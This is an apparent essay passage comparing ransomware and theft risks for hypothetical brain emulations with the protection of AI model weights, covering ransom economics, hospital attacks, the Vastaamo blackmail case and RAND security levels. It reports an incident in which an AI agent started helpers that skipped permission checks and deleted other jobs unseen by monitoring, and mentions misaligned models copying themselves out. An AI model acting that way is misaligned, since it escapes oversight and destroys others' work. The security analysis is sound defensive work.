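Some attackers have since dropped encryption. In early 2021 a gang called CL0P stole files from more than 100 organisations without locking anything, and Coveware, which helps victims respond to ransomware, estimates that close to 25% of those organisations paid. *Extortion-Only Attacks Increase, With Data Theft Dominating Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that data theft was behind most ransomware claims by June 2026.

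The first attackers to target emulations might go back to encryption, because copying an emulation would take much longer than encrypting it. Copying 3 petabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link would take about 28 days.

### Lockout, destruction and copying

The attacker could threaten to keep the emulation stopped, to destroy it, or to keep or release a copy. A backup helps with only some of these threats.

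| Threat | What the custodian wants from the attacker | Does a backup help? | Can the custodian check that the attacker delivered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the emulation stopped | A working key | Partly, because an older version can run instead | Yes, by restarting the emulation |
| Destroying it | Its latest state, intact | Partly, for the same reason | Yes, by restarting the emulation |
| Keeping or releasing a copy | Deletion of every copy | No | No |

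A backup is useful only if the attacker can't reach it. Backups as frequent as the ones Hanson expects would have to stay connected to the host, where an attacker with the stolen passwords might be able to delete them too. The custodian could use storage that prevents anyone from deleting data for 30 days. Or it could keep a weekly copy offline, which is safer but may be up to a week old. An emulation running at 100 times normal speed could then lose almost two years of memories.

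Copies on several hosts might not help either if one program infected them all. In 2017 the WannaCry program infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service, according to *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*. The custodian would also need clean machines to restore the backup on, and finding 40,000 spare chips could take time.

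No backup, however recent or well guarded, does anything about a stolen copy.

### What the captive would experience

A paused emulation experiences nothing, so it wouldn't suffer even if the attacker kept it stopped for ten years. But if the attacker left it running and cut it off from everyone, it would experience the whole wait. At 100 times normal speed, a 72-hour ransom deadline would mean 7,200 hours alone, or 300 days.

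Few attackers could afford this at first. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed. At the current estimate of up to $80,000 an hour for normal speed, 72 hours at 100 times that speed would cost up to $576 million. If the price fell to $8 an hour, the same run would cost $57,600, much less than a typical ransom today. If the emulation already ran that fast, the attacker could leave it running on the custodian's machines and pay nothing.

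The custodian might also isolate an emulation by accident. Staff who discover ransomware usually disconnect infected machines from the network to stop it from spreading. This would amount to solitary confinement for an emulation, so staff would do better to pause it first if they were confident they could restart it. An attacker could also threaten to torture the emulation or a copy of it, and relatives might pay far more to prevent that than to recover a file.

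### Does an older snapshot save the person?

Suppose a custodian saves a snapshot of Ruth, an emulated teacher, on Sunday. An attacker destroys her on Wednesday, and the custodian restores the snapshot. One view is that Ruth has survived and lost three days of memory, as she might have after a blow to the head. Another is that Wednesday's Ruth is dead, and someone very like her has taken her place.

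*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) describes both positions among people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival. Some believe that every branch of a person immediately becomes a separate person, so ending a branch is a death. Others think a person consists mainly of memories, so deleting a branch may sometimes be acceptable if the memories persist elsewhere. Even on this second view, the attack did some harm, because nobody else has Ruth's memories of Monday to Wednesday.

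Opinion is split on the simpler question of whether any copy could be the same person. Of the 22 practitioners whom McKenzie and colleagues surveyed, 73% at least leaned towards seeing an emulation as a genuine revival, and 23% leaned the other way. These practitioners are probably more optimistic than most people. McKenzie and colleagues also cite a survey of philosophers about a teletransporter, an imaginary machine that destroys a traveller and builds an exact copy elsewhere. About 40% considered this death and 35% survival.

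Many people think that a patient would survive having their neurons replaced with artificial ones, one at a time, but would not survive being scanned and copied. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that these views are inconsistent. They imagine replacing every neuron at the same instant, which differs from gradual replacement only in speed and from copying only in where the new brain ends up. They think neither difference could determine whether the patient survives.

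A sceptic could accept all of that and conclude that the patient dies in every case. Wiley and Koene may be right that copying is as good as gradual replacement, but they assume that the copy continues from the brain's final state, and Ruth's snapshot doesn't. They point out that an old man can have survived since childhood without remembering any of it, so forgetting is not the same as dying. But the old man's life is a continuation of the child's. Nobody continues the life of Wednesday's Ruth, because the woman who wakes from the backup continues from Sunday's.

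The comparison with a head injury seems fairly convincing for a gap of five minutes or even three days, but much less so for a gap of ten years, in which Ruth might have married, changed her beliefs and raised a child the restored Ruth wouldn't know. Hanson's emulations would regard the end of a short-lived copy as something they chose not to remember, but Ruth didn't choose this. Asking the restored Ruth wouldn't help, because she remembers nothing after Sunday and would feel that she had survived, whichever view was correct.

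Ransomware complicates restoring from a backup because the locked emulation still exists. If the custodian restored Ruth from Sunday's snapshot and the police found the attacker's key a month later, there would be two Ruths with a claim to the same job and home. A custodian who erased the locked version to avoid this would, on the branching view, be carrying out the attacker's threat. Before any attack, Ruth could leave instructions stating how old a snapshot she would accept and how long to wait before using it.

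### When would it be worth paying?

A simple rule for deciding whether to pay compares the demand with what the payment is likely to achieve. Let *V* be the value of getting the emulation back, *D* the demand, *p*₀ the chance of recovery without paying, and *p*₁ the chance with paying. Paying is worthwhile only if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* > *D*.

Suppose Ruth's family values her recovery at $10 million, somewhat less than the value US regulators place on preventing one death. Paying the ransom has an 80% chance of producing a working key, and the backup, if there is one, has an independent 90% chance of restoring her. If the family pays and has a backup, there is a 2% chance that both the key and the backup fail and she is not recovered.

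| Situation | Chance without paying | Chance with paying | Most it is worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 0% | 80% | $8 million |
| A backup that the family accepts as Ruth | 90% | 98% | $800,000 |
| A backup that the family regards as someone else | 0% | 80% | $8 million |

A good backup therefore cuts the largest sensible ransom by nine-tenths, but only if the family thinks the restored copy would be Ruth. If they doubt it, the attacker could get $7.2 million more.

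The rule's result also depends on who applies it. A custodian might value Ruth only at the fees she paid and refuse a demand that her family would gladly meet. The attacker would want to know the most her family would pay. A stolen copy of Ruth could probably reveal this, and the attacker could even rehearse the negotiation with the copy.

Negotiation does lower ransoms. New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) reported on a clinic whose attackers wanted $1.5 million and settled for $435,000 after a weekend of bargaining. The clinic felt it couldn't hold out longer because its patients needed care. It was running again by the end of Monday.

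### Paying for a copy to disappear

The clinic could tell that it had got what it paid for because its computers worked, but a custodian who pays an attacker to delete a stolen snapshot can't verify the deletion. The attacker could film someone smashing a drive and keep a copy on another. Attestation might show what one computer was running, but it couldn't rule out other copies.

The rule still applies in principle. If $10 million were at stake and payment raised the chance of deletion from 5% to 15%, paying up to $1 million would make sense. But the custodian has no good way to estimate either percentage, because it can't tell whether an attacker has deleted the copy or secretly kept it. The attacker can also demand more money after the first payment, for as long as the copy exists.

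Victims who pay criminals to delete ordinary stolen data or keep an attack secret can't rely on getting what they paid for. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) reports that when police took down the LockBit gang in Operation Cronos, they found evidence that criminals often keep data after the victim pays. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes how someone leaked the internal chats of a gang that specialises in data theft, identifying several victims who had paid to keep their attacks secret. Even an attacker who meant to keep the promise could be hacked.

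A gang has some reason to be honest, because nobody will pay a known cheat. It would have less reason to be honest about a stolen emulation. The median ransom in the cases that Coveware handled in the third quarter of 2026 was $400,000, while a million copies of one suitable worker might earn a captor up to $30 million a year at the wages Hanson predicts. Business records lose value as they age, but a skilled worker who needs no salary might remain useful for decades. Paying for deletion therefore looks like a bad purchase, even for a family that would pay almost anything to have the emulation deleted.

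### Deaths in attacked hospitals

Hospitals provide the best measurements of how ransomware affects people who depend on the locked computers. McGlave and colleagues identified 74 ransomware attacks on 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021, and linked them to records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. They looked at patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, and compared them with earlier patients and with patients at other hospitals in the same state.

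In the final version of the study, by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), these patients' in-hospital death rate rose by 34–38%, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Straw and colleagues cite the team's estimate that the attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients, or about one a month.

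The exact size of the effect is uncertain. One of the two main comparisons in the early version gave a smaller rise of 21%, which was on the edge of statistical significance. That version also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, so some of the patients may have been close to death already. It found no extra deaths at neighbouring hospitals, but Straw and colleagues describe one attack during which the rate of survival with good brain function after cardiac arrest fell from 40% to 4.5% at nearby hospitals. Both results could be right if the harm falls mostly on emergencies in which minutes matter.

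The review by Straw and colleagues also mentions a 2024 attack on a British medical supplier that reportedly caused 170 incidents of harm to patients, with one confirmed death. In all of these cases, people got worse while they waited for the computers to work again. A paused emulation doesn't get worse, so its custodian could refuse a demand for months while the police looked for the decryption key. Waiting would be harder if other people needed the emulation, for instance if it was their surgeon.

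### Blackmail with therapy notes

The attack on Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, is the closest anyone has come to holding the contents of people's minds to ransom. In November 2018 Aleksanteri Kivimäki broke into its systems and downloaded the patient database, according to Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026). Protos' *Hacker jailed for blackmailing therapy patients for bitcoin* reports that he tried to extort 40 bitcoins from the company, then tried to extort the patients. The charges in the court judgment, Oikeus.fi's *Tuomio R23 3965*, date the extortion of patients to October 2020, almost two years after the theft.

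Each patient received a demand for €200. Kivimäki published information about roughly 33,000 people, and Straw and colleagues report that the blackmail contributed to one patient's suicide. Dark Reading reports that in 2024 a court convicted Kivimäki of 20,745 attempts at aggravated blackmail and 20 completed offences, which suggests that only about one patient in a thousand paid. But some notes were already online when the demands arrived, so a promise not to publish can't have been very convincing.

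The legal process was slow and offered the patients little. An appeal court sentenced Kivimäki to six years and 11 months in February 2026, and the Supreme Court refused to hear his case in July. By then the police were looking for him, and The Record reports that his lawyer believed he had left Finland. *Vastaamo-uhrien korvausten maksimi 2 000 euroon* (Piiroinen, 2026) reports that victims can receive between €1,000 and €2,000, depending on how sensitive their notes were. The case still wasn't over on 30 November, when a prosecutor asked for a suspended sentence of just under 18 months for a second man accused of helping (*Syyttäjä vaatii ulkomaalaismiehelle ehdollista vankeutta Vastaamon kiristysjutussa*, Suomenmaa, 2026).

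A blackmailer with a stolen emulation would be unlikely to run out of material, because the emulation could answer questions that no therapist's notes cover. The blackmailer could also send demands to everyone whose secrets the emulation remembered, as Kivimäki did to Vastaamo's patients.

### Should the law forbid payment?

Most victims advised by professional negotiators now refuse to pay. Coveware says nearly 80% of incidents end without a ransom payment. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports that the share of clients who paid at another firm, GuidePoint Security, fell from 50% to just under 21% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, although the lower figure represents only about six of 29 clients. Trent (2026), in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*, cites a Chainalysis estimate that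 about 28% of victims paid in 2025, for a total of roughly $820 million.

By contrast, a survey by the security company Proofpoint, summarised by SC Media, found that 58% of extorted organisations in Britain pay, and that 22% of those face further demands. These figures probably differ so much from Coveware's and GuidePoint's because they cover different victims. Coveware's and GuidePoint's clients have expert help, while a survey's results depend on who answers it. The fall in payments seems better established than the exact payment rate.

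We should not count on the same restraint when the hostage is a person. Coveware explains that once a company can restore its operations, paying for deletion becomes a legal question "rather than a survival question". For an emulation with no backup, paying would be a question of survival. In the earlier example, even a family with a backup it trusted would be wise to pay the current median ransom of $400,000 for a key.

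Governments have begun to restrict ransom payments. In July 2025 the British government announced plans to stop public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, including the National Health Service, from paying ransoms. Private businesses would have to tell the government before they paid. Since May 2025, Australia has required larger businesses to report any payment within 72 hours. North Carolina and Florida had already banned payments by state agencies and local governments.

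The argument for a ban is that every payment finances the next attack. A family thinks about its own relative and ignores the strangers the gang will use the money to attack. In the example without a backup, paying gives an 80% chance of saving Ruth. If each ransom led on average to more than 0.8 further permanent losses, a ban that prevented the payment would save more people than it doomed. Nobody has a good estimate of that number, even for ordinary ransomware. A ban might also protect custodians from pressure, since an attacker gains little by threatening someone who can't legally pay.

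A ban on paying ransoms works only if attackers believe families will obey it. Attackers would have good reason to test it, and the first families to obey would lose someone for the benefit of people they would never meet. Other families would pay secretly and then be unable to ask the police for help without confessing. Colombia tried to criminalise ransom payments for kidnapped people in 1993, but its Constitutional Court struck down much of the law, partly because it punished people for trying to save a life.

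The evidence from kidnapping doesn't clearly favour a ban on paying ransoms. A 1991 Italian law let judges freeze the assets of victims' families. Kidnappings there became rare, but they had already been falling for years. In 2017 the think tank New America examined Western hostages of militant groups and found no clear link between a country's refusal to pay and how many of its citizens were taken. European hostages, whose governments often paid, were much more likely to come home than American ones. A ban may reduce ransomware attacks more than kidnappings, because the attackers mostly want money and can easily switch to victims in another country, though that would help only the country with the ban and not the victims elsewhere.

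A narrower law could forbid payment for deletion but allow payment for a key. Families would not lose much, because a promise to delete a copy is worth little, and they could still pay to try to recover a relative whose file was locked. Attackers would probably respond by selling the key and the promise together. The law would still stop payments from anyone who had a working backup and wanted only the promise, and many of today's attackers make their money from such payments.

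## How does protecting an emulation compare with protecting AI model weights today?

Stopping thieves from copying an emulation is the surest way to spare a family from deciding whether to pay a ransom. AI companies already face a similar problem in protecting their models. A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

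Weights are the closest thing to an emulation that anyone protects today, because they are expensive to make but cheap to copy, and they work for whoever holds them, whereas a stolen medical record can only be read. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief with the weights could also ignore the company's safeguards and monitoring.

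A stolen model would be much easier to run than a stolen emulation. RAND puts the largest models' weights in the terabytes. Two terabytes would fit in the memory of 25 H100 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, those would rent for about $50 an hour, while the 40,000 chips an emulation might need would rent for $80,000 an hour. A gang that stole a model could start using it the same day. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time has already leaked permanently. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

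### Attackers, routes and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each one. It then defined five security levels, one for each class. A company at the third level (SL3), for example, can probably stop the third class and attackers with fewer resources.

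| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | A second login check, access logs, encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, approval by more than one person, software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
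| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most | Complete isolation from outside networks, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

Many of the 38 routes involve no hacking, such as bribing or blackmailing an employee, getting an accomplice hired, or breaking into the building. Others cost less than people expect, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Eight are probably feasible for states but not for criminals, so a company that plans only for criminals may leave them unguarded.

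Strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. A company might guard its main data centre perfectly and still lose the weights from a forgotten copy elsewhere. *Security*, a May 2025 talk about data centres and model weights, mentioned that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops.

RAND's experts largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The scale is therefore a better guide to stopping criminals than to stopping states. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

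The SL5 Task Force, a group of engineers, wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is a first draft of the requirements. It considers an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

Thiergart and colleagues' design keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", groups of computers inside a network with no connection to the outside world. (These are much larger than the protected areas inside a processor that engineers also call enclaves.) Only tested and signed code may run there, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. Nobody may be alone in the rooms that house the network. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and it leaves some hard problems open,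 including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without a government's help.

### Where the AI companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were not fully at SL3, which is "well below what you need" against a country like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and should be required to. Reuters could not verify the report.

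Other news outlets summarised the rating differently. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both companies below SL3. The difference matters for whether they can stop criminals and insiders, as SL3 is supposed to, but on either account neither company can reliably keep out a capable state.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the exact level, but an outsider can't see every protection or every weakness, so the true level could be higher or lower. Anthropic concedes the larger point in its own risk report, published in August.

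According to a security blog's account of that document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. It treats sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several previously unknown software flaws, as out of scope. Anthropic says no leading AI developer can yet stop them. Excluding sophisticated insiders is especially relevant to emulations, because a trusted technician might copy a snapshot without breaking in.

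The report lists ten protections for weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access, a list of the only programs allowed to run, and hourly login checks for powerful accounts. Anthropic had described some of them in 2025, when it strengthened its defences against non-state attackers. The public version of the August report blacks out caveats about six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell how well the protections work.

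The same report describes two security failures in which nobody stole weights. In one, in April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use several models, including one that Anthropic had not released to the public. They had access to that model for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the gap within 90 minutes of learning about it. If strangers obtained a similar key to an emulation, they could question it or put it to work without copying anything.

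In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started helper agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. If the cluster had been hosting emulations, one of those jobs might have been a person. Nobody had noticed the helpers before the deletion, because the company's monitoring didn't cover them. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check.

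RAND's levels would not measure this second risk, because they concern only the theft of weights. A host could earn a high rating and still be bad at preventing tampering, false sights and sounds, or deletion. The SL5 draft also aims to protect integrity and availability.

### The two cases side by side

The right-hand column of this table rests on reasoning and on the estimates in earlier sections, since no human scan or emulation exists.

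| | AI model weights | Human scan or emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Terabytes | Perhaps 600 terabytes for a scan's list of connections and 3 petabytes for an emulation's state |
| Number of copies | Many, on the servers that answer customers | A few backups of a scan, but perhaps thousands of lawful copies of a popular worker |
| How long the secret matters | Probably a few years | At least 80 years |
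| Can the owner replace it? | Yes, by training another model | No, if scanning destroyed the brain |
| Who is harmed by theft | The company, and anyone the thief uses the model against | The person, every illicit copy, and people whose secrets the person knew |
| Who pays for security | The company, from sales and investment | The person, the family or the emulation, perhaps for decades |
| Consent | The company decides how to use the model | The person can set terms before the scan, and a running emulation can object if anyone is listening |
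| Do answers leak it? | Yes, customers can train another model on them | Partly, because an imitation would lack whatever the person never revealed |

For a custodian, the most important difference is probably that a scan stays worth stealing for much longer than model weights do. According to the blog, GLM 5.3, which is freely available, is about as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. If so, a thief who wanted a model like Mythos 5 in August 2026 could have downloaded GLM 5.3 instead. A scan of a particular person has no such substitute. If a defence had a 2% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 4% chance of failing within two years and about an 80% chance within 80 years. Security that is adequate for weights could therefore be far too weak for a scan.

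The consequences of a theft also differ. RAND points out that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. After an emulation was stolen, it would still be worth hunting down the remaining copies, because each time someone started another one, there might be another victim. The custodian would also still have to protect newer snapshots, which would contain memories that the stolen one lacked.

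### Measures that carry over

Keeping fewer copies would help protect emulations as it does weights, although a custodian needs some backups, whereas an AI company can retrain a lost model. Restricting access should carry over even better. RAND recommends that staff work with weights through software that answers their requests but prevents them from copying the file. Proofreaders of a brain scan could use similar software. Each needs to see only a small block of tissue at a time, so the software could show thousands of people different blocks without letting them export any.

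Some proofreaders might photograph their screens, but they would have to capture an enormous number of blocks and fit them together. UK Biobank's leaks were so large because researchers could take whole files away.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they couldn't work without severely harming legitimate use. Thiergart and colleagues rely on such a limit as a last defence, so that stealing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attack. They say this works only if the model is much larger than the answers it has to send out.

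An emulation passes that test more easily than a popular AI model does, because it is larger and, as one person, needs to send out much less data. Under a hardware limit of 4 megabits a second, roughly enough for one video call, a thief would need 46 days to send out 2 terabytes of weights, 38 years for a 600-terabyte scan and 190 years for a 3-petabyte emulation. An AI company couldn't set the limit so low. Sending a million customers 200 bytes of text a second each would take 200 megabytes a second, enough to send out 2 terabytes of weights in under three hours.

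The margin would shrink if the emulation ran faster. At 100 times normal speed it might need 100 times as much bandwidth, and the thief would then need less than two years. The limit would also block offsite backups. The SL5 draft lets staff carry larger transfers between sites on encrypted drives, but a snapshot would fill about 100 of them, and each trip would give a dishonest courier a chance to steal data.

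More seriously, a limit on outgoing data protects the file but not the secrets in it. An intruder who controlled the host could question the emulation and send out only the answers, and a password is only a few bytes. AI companies have a similar difficulty with their research ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* treats these separately from weights because someone can pass them on in a brief conversation, and it lists 44 ways they might leak. An emulation would need both kinds of protection because it is a very large file containing facts short enough to memorise.

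Applying the rule that two people must approve any access to weights would make it harder for a lone technician to steal an emulation. Requiring tested and signed code would make it harder to slip a backdoor into the emulation software. Confidential computing, which RAND's experts saw as an important next step in 2024, looks less dependable after attacks on processors' protections in 2025 and 2026.

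### Copying through conversation

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without getting its weights. In distillation, the rival asks the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese companies accused of copying Anthropic's models.

In its August report, Anthropic counts an attack as successful if the attacker collects about 10,000 transcripts or more and a model trained on them gets noticeably better at high-risk tasks such as coding, hacking or biology. To make this harder, Anthropic shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning rather than all of it, and uses a smaller model to shorten and rewrite the explanations that the main model produces between steps. In Anthropic's tests, these changes clearly reduced what a model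 trained on the transcripts learned about coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. The company says the defences are not yet highly robust against a determined attacker.

An emulation would leak in a similar way whenever it talked to anyone. An emulated tax adviser who saw 20 clients a day would have 10,000 conversations in 500 working days. Each client would hear only a few of them, but the adviser's employer could record them all and train an ordinary AI model to give the same advice in the same manner. Someone might then use the model to replace the adviser or deceive her friends.

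People with bodies can already be imitated by AI trained on their words, which requires no break-in that security staff could detect. The harm would mostly be to the person's income and reputation, because an imitation of someone's advice is much less likely than a stolen emulation to be a conscious copy who could suffer. But a custodian able to record an emulation's brain activity as well as its words could train a far more faithful imitation, making the distinction between imitating someone and copying them less clear.

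Anthropic's defences would be hard to apply to a person, because another program would have to rewrite what the emulation said before anyone heard it, and few people would accept that. RAND suggests limiting how many questions each customer can ask, which would work better for an emulation employed as an adviser, but not for one who is a friend. An emulation has a natural advantage in that listeners hear only what it chooses to say, not the reasoning behind it.

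Stopping imitation could also make theft more tempting. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closes off easier ways to get at a model's abilities. A company that couldn't hire or imitate an emulated expert might likewise pay a thief for a copy. Offering lawful copies at a reasonable price might protect the expert better, if she agreed to it.

### When protection becomes captivity

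RAND's list of attackers includes disloyal employees but not the AI company itself. That makes sense for weights, because the company owns them and wants to keep them. But a custodian's interests might conflict with an emulation's. A custodian could reach SL5 and still run a thousand copies of someone against their will, behind security that kept out police and journalists as well as thieves.

Requiring approval from two people doesn't help if both work for the custodian and follow its instructions. It would help more if one of them answered to someone else. Before being scanned, a person could give a friend or an independent trustee one of the shares needed to open the file. Once the emulation was running, though, this would no longer restrain the host's operator.

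The isolation rules in the SL5 draft would come close to imprisonment for an emulation. They forbid any connection between the protected network and the outside world, and ban microphones, cameras and video calls from the rooms that house it. A model that does research inside a company can work under those rules, but an emulation's family couldn't phone it. Visitors would need a cleared escort at all times, and staff would log what the visitors did. Letters would stay in a separate area until software had screened them for anything that might manipulate the emulation, and a person might read the suspicious ones.

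Thiergart and colleagues also consider that a misaligned AI model (one whose aims conflict with its developer's) might try to copy itself out of the building. They treat this as a kind of insider threat and note that the defences against foreign spies would mostly work against it too. The same defences would stop an emulation from leaving. Chomanski's proposal depends on emulations being able to move away from bad hosts, and at 4 megabits a second, moving would take 190 years. A custodian could transfer the emulation on drives instead, but only if the custodian was willing to let it go.

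RAND's higher security levels include complete records of everything staff do with model weights, and software that detects unusual behaviour. Even careful monitoring of an emulation would intrude on a person's privacy, and recording everything it says or perceives would create a second collection of its secrets, which might be much smaller and easier to steal than the emulation. Custodians should log who opens, copies, pauses or changes an emulation, but leave its conversations out of the log unless it agrees.

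SL5 also puts security ahead of availability. RAND suggests, for example, that nobody should be able to recover a lost key. A company might accept losing a model to keep it secret, since it can train another. The same policy could kill an emulation, and the person whose brain was scanned should make that choice.

A workable compromise for emulations that want ordinary lives is a connection to the outside world that is fast enough for calls but too slow for someone to steal the emulation, with a separate, supervised way to move to another host. A determined state could probably still get past these protections. In 2024, RAND doubted that ordinary products and methods could defend an internet-connected system against such an attacker. But an emulation might reasonably prefer that risk to complete isolation.

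### What could a clinic or archive manage?

Two of the richest AI companies have only just reached SL3, or not quite, so a clinic seems unlikely to do better. Some health organisations fall short of even SL1, for which RAND's list includes access controls, access logs and at least an attempt at encryption. The exposed medical-image servers that Yaben and colleagues found had no encryption and required no password. Those servers are a sample of the worst-run systems, so they don't show how secure an average hospital is, but patients can't easily tell which kind of hospital they are dealing with.

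In its later work on research ideas, RAND describes the measures at the lower levels as close to ordinary good practice in the industry. The difficulty for a small archive is paying for them year after year. SL2, for instance, calls for qualified security staff to be available at all times. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one specialist on duty takes about five people. If each cost $200,000 a year, the archive would spend $1 million a year.

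With 100 scans, that is $10,000 per scan every year. To pay in advance, a person would need to leave about $500,000, assuming it earned 2% a year after inflation. With 10,000 scans, each would cost $100 a year, or $5,000 in advance. Small archives would therefore do better to share a security team or hand their scans to a larger institution. But a larger collection would attract better attackers, possibly including some that SL2 can't stop.

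Unlike an AI company, an archive doesn't have to serve millions of customers or let hundreds of researchers experiment with its files, so it can disconnect a finished scan from every network and lock it away. RAND's SL5 recommendations include the same isolation for weights that aren't in use. A modest archive with a good vault might therefore resist remote hackers better than OpenAI or Anthropic can. It would still have to guard against burglars and its own staff, and it would lose most of its advantage whenever someone needed to work on the scan.

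Early emulations would probably run in data centres like those that AI companies use, since few clinics could house 40,000 chips. They would start with whatever security those data centres had. That security might protect them from criminals, but less well from states or sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic doesn't expect to stop.

The security a scan needs also depends on whose it is. A former defence minister's scan could hold secrets that a state would spend millions to obtain. A retired teacher's scan may never interest a foreign intelligence service, so SL3 might be enough for her as long as it was maintained. But custodians can't assume that a scan without valuable secrets won't be a target, because a thief might want any skilled and cooperative person as a worker.

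Governments may help AI companies because they see the strongest models as a matter of national security. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's original framework, proposes a national effort in the United States to reach that level. Taxpayers have less reason to protect one dead person's scan, unless the person knew state secrets or society came to depend on emulated workers.

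Regulators could at least make custodians meet a minimum security level. RAND studied how governments enforce security standards in nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and concluded that success depends on capable institutions, clear requirements, compliance checks and penalties for failure. For emulations, the checks matter most because they could cover the custodian's own conduct, which no security level measures. Inspectors could count the copies a custodian was running and compare the total with the number people had agreed to.

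On 30 November, Anthropic put off training its next model by six weeks to improve safety and security. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as ready to extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory. A clinic that couldn't afford adequate security could also preserve a patient's brain and put off scanning it, perhaps for decades. Hackers can't copy preserved tissue over a network, and its theft would be obvious. But there would be no backup, and a fire or a failed business could destroy the brain before anyone scanned it.

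## Do attackers or defenders have the advantage, and would openness help?

A clinic that preserves a brain and puts off scanning it is betting that computers will become easier to defend. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the stability of relations between countries could depend on the same bet. They draw four conclusions:

1. Emulation would be fairly safe if owners could keep control of their computing time, but destabilising if others could easily steal it.
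2. Emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual.
3. It may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more people would then become emulations at the start. They are less confident of this.
4. Publishing the technology would make it safer if custodians can secure the computers that run emulations, and perhaps more dangerous if they can't.

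They tentatively expect that custodians can secure the computers, so they favour open research and open-source software. All four conclusions rest on argument, and AI has changed several of the assumptions behind them.

### Stealing computing time

Criminals already steal computing time, often to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. The thief makes some money and the owner pays for the electricity. If emulations existed, a thief could use the same machines to run more emulations as workers or soldiers.

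In an interview with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Peter Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, explained why an emulation that gained more computers could upset the balance of power (notes in *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*, 2015). A billionaire who leads badly will probably build a bad organisation, because money doesn't make people easier to manage. An emulation, by contrast, could fill new machines with copies of itself that shared its goals, so a thousand times the resources could give it a thousand times the capacity.

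Eckersley also worried that groups of emulations that feared each other might attack first. Imagine two groups with equal numbers of machines. A successful attack gives the attacker all of the other group's machines, while a failed one costs the attacker half of its own. Let *q* be the chance that an attack succeeds, and *r* the chance that the other group will attack if you wait. On average, attacking leaves you with 2*q* + (1 − *q*)/2 times the machines you started with, and waiting leaves you with 1 − *rq* times as many. Attacking is therefore better if

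*q* > 0.5 / (1.5 + *r*).

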